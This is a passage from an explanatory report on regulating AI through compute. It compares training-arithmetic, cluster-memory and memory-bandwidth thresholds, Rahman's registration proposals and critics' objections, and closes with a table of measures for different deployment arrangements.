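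The November rule also formally removed a control on models themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added a control on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. Such a control targets the parameters that all copies of a model share, but it has no effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

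### Registering clusters by memory

Some rules set thresholds for whole clusters, because a single chip is rarely a concern. Rahman describes two definitions of the clusters covered. The lapsed federal order covered clusters that had links of over 300 gigabits a second and could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A treaty proposed in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues would require registration of clusters above the arithmetic speed of 16 H100s, a threshold about 6,300 times lower.

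Both definitions measure size by arithmetic. Rahman points out that clusters with the same arithmetic speed can differ more than threefold in memory, which determines how large a model they can train. Rahman therefore recommends requiring registration for any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either arithmetic speed or memory (1,280 GB of HBM).

At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB of memory is enough to train a model of 80 billion parameters. This is close to Rahman's estimate of 91 billion for the largest model that an unregistered cluster could train alone if the rule also counted memory. Under a rule that counts only arithmetic, the figure is 240 billion. Rahman expects the change to raise the cost of illicit training by about half.

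Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed every current training threshold using only clusters too small to fall under existing or proposed registration rules. This is an extrapolation, because the simulator relies on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 sites, and the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, reached only a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman is confident that developers can cross the thresholds, but much less sure how good the resulting models would be.

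Rahman also recommends a registry of chips that can confirm their own location, which rates higher than the memory limit, though today's chips can't do this. Whistleblower rewards would need no new hardware but would reveal little about a foreign government's project. Rahman also supports short-notice inspections, citing the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites. The paper advises against monitoring internet traffic, which agrees with the earlier calculation that low-communication training can look like ordinary serving.

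Rahman's limit applies to gigabytes of memory, while the January export rule applies to gigabytes per second. Capacity determines how large a model a cluster can hold, and bandwidth determines how fast it can serve one. Sixteen H100s would stay within Rahman's limit and could hold Kimi K2.6 with 780 GB left for caches. At 30% of their rated bandwidth, they could serve it to about 1,000 users at about 20 tokens a second each. They could instead hold all eight specialised models from the earlier comparison. A registry that catches training can therefore miss a good deal of serving.

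The burden on honest users depends on the exact limit. Rahman says that research workstations, ordinary eight-chip servers with 640 GB, and rendering farms with graphics memory would all fall well below it. That is true of servers with H100s, but a server with eight B200s has about 1,500 GB and the 16-bit speed of 18 H100s, so its owner would have to register it. Five Rubin chips would exceed the memory limit. Elsewhere the paper mentions 4,000 GB as the level for registration. That would weaken the memory limit but still not exempt the B200 server, because its arithmetic speed alone exceeds the arithmetic limit.

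### The case against these rules

Critics' best evidence comes from export controls, where NVIDIA twice designed chips that were just outside the limits. Adding a measure closes one gap but requires more testing and paperwork, and chip makers may find another gap. The January rule already requires five performance figures and a laboratory certificate for each application.

A Hyperdimensional article argues against compute thresholds altogether. A fixed threshold gradually covers small firms as computing gets cheaper, while a higher one misses models that would once have counted as advanced, because developers learn to use computing more efficiently. The article notes that models with only 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. It predicts that trying to control AI through its models will push development out of sight, and it favours having governments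 build institutions that can cope with whatever AI people make.

One option is to base the threshold partly on training cost. Later versions of California's vetoed bill applied to training runs that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations that $100 million buys rises as computing gets cheaper, but slowly. Rahman estimates that operations per dollar improve 1.37-fold a year, while Epoch AI expects the largest runs to grow 4.6-fold a year. A cost limit would protect small firms, but it would not keep the number of covered models small.

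A drawback of counting memory bandwidth is that it mostly restricts serving, and most serving is ordinary work for paying customers. Cheaper bandwidth lets small operators run large models with few users, so limiting it could strengthen the large firms that already have enough traffic to fill their batches.

Kryś and colleagues still expect computing power to be worth regulating. Low-communication training changes where chips can be, but not how many a developer needs. Large companies can also adopt any method that works for volunteers. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's parameters doesn't by itself spread its abilities widely, because running it at scale takes specialised hardware that few people can afford. This supports counting memory bandwidth for open-weight models, since regulators can no longer control their parameters. The argument is weaker for models small enough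 to run on a laptop.

Hyperdimensional, which criticises compute thresholds, accepts that they work as a rough way to identify the few largest developers and get them to talk to the government. A threshold used this way only determines whom regulators should question, so an occasional mistake does less harm than it would in a ban.

### Matching the measure to the arrangement

Rule-writers can combine measures, and some arrangements need two. The table gives the best fit for each arrangement. Some of its suggestions go beyond the US and EU rules described above. None of those rules counts a data centre's total memory bandwidth or a cluster's memory, which Rahman recommends counting, and none adds up the training arithmetic of all of a firm's models.

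| Arrangement | Measure that covers it best | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| One giant model trained at one site | Training arithmetic | Inactive parameters, and ability gained while serving |
| One model trained across several sites | Cluster arithmetic or memory, whichever limit is reached first, with linked sites counted together | Clusters below both limits |
| Many copies of one firm's model | Total memory bandwidth of the firm's data centres | What the copies are doing |
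| Many copies of an open-weight model | Training arithmetic before release, then limits on chips' memory bandwidth | Chips already sold, and chips that rely on SRAM |
| Several specialised models from one firm | Training arithmetic added up across the firm's models, with lower limits for sensitive fields | Models that the firm adapts from another developer's |
| Small models on ordinary computers | No hardware measure; rules on particular uses fit better | Uses that nobody reports |
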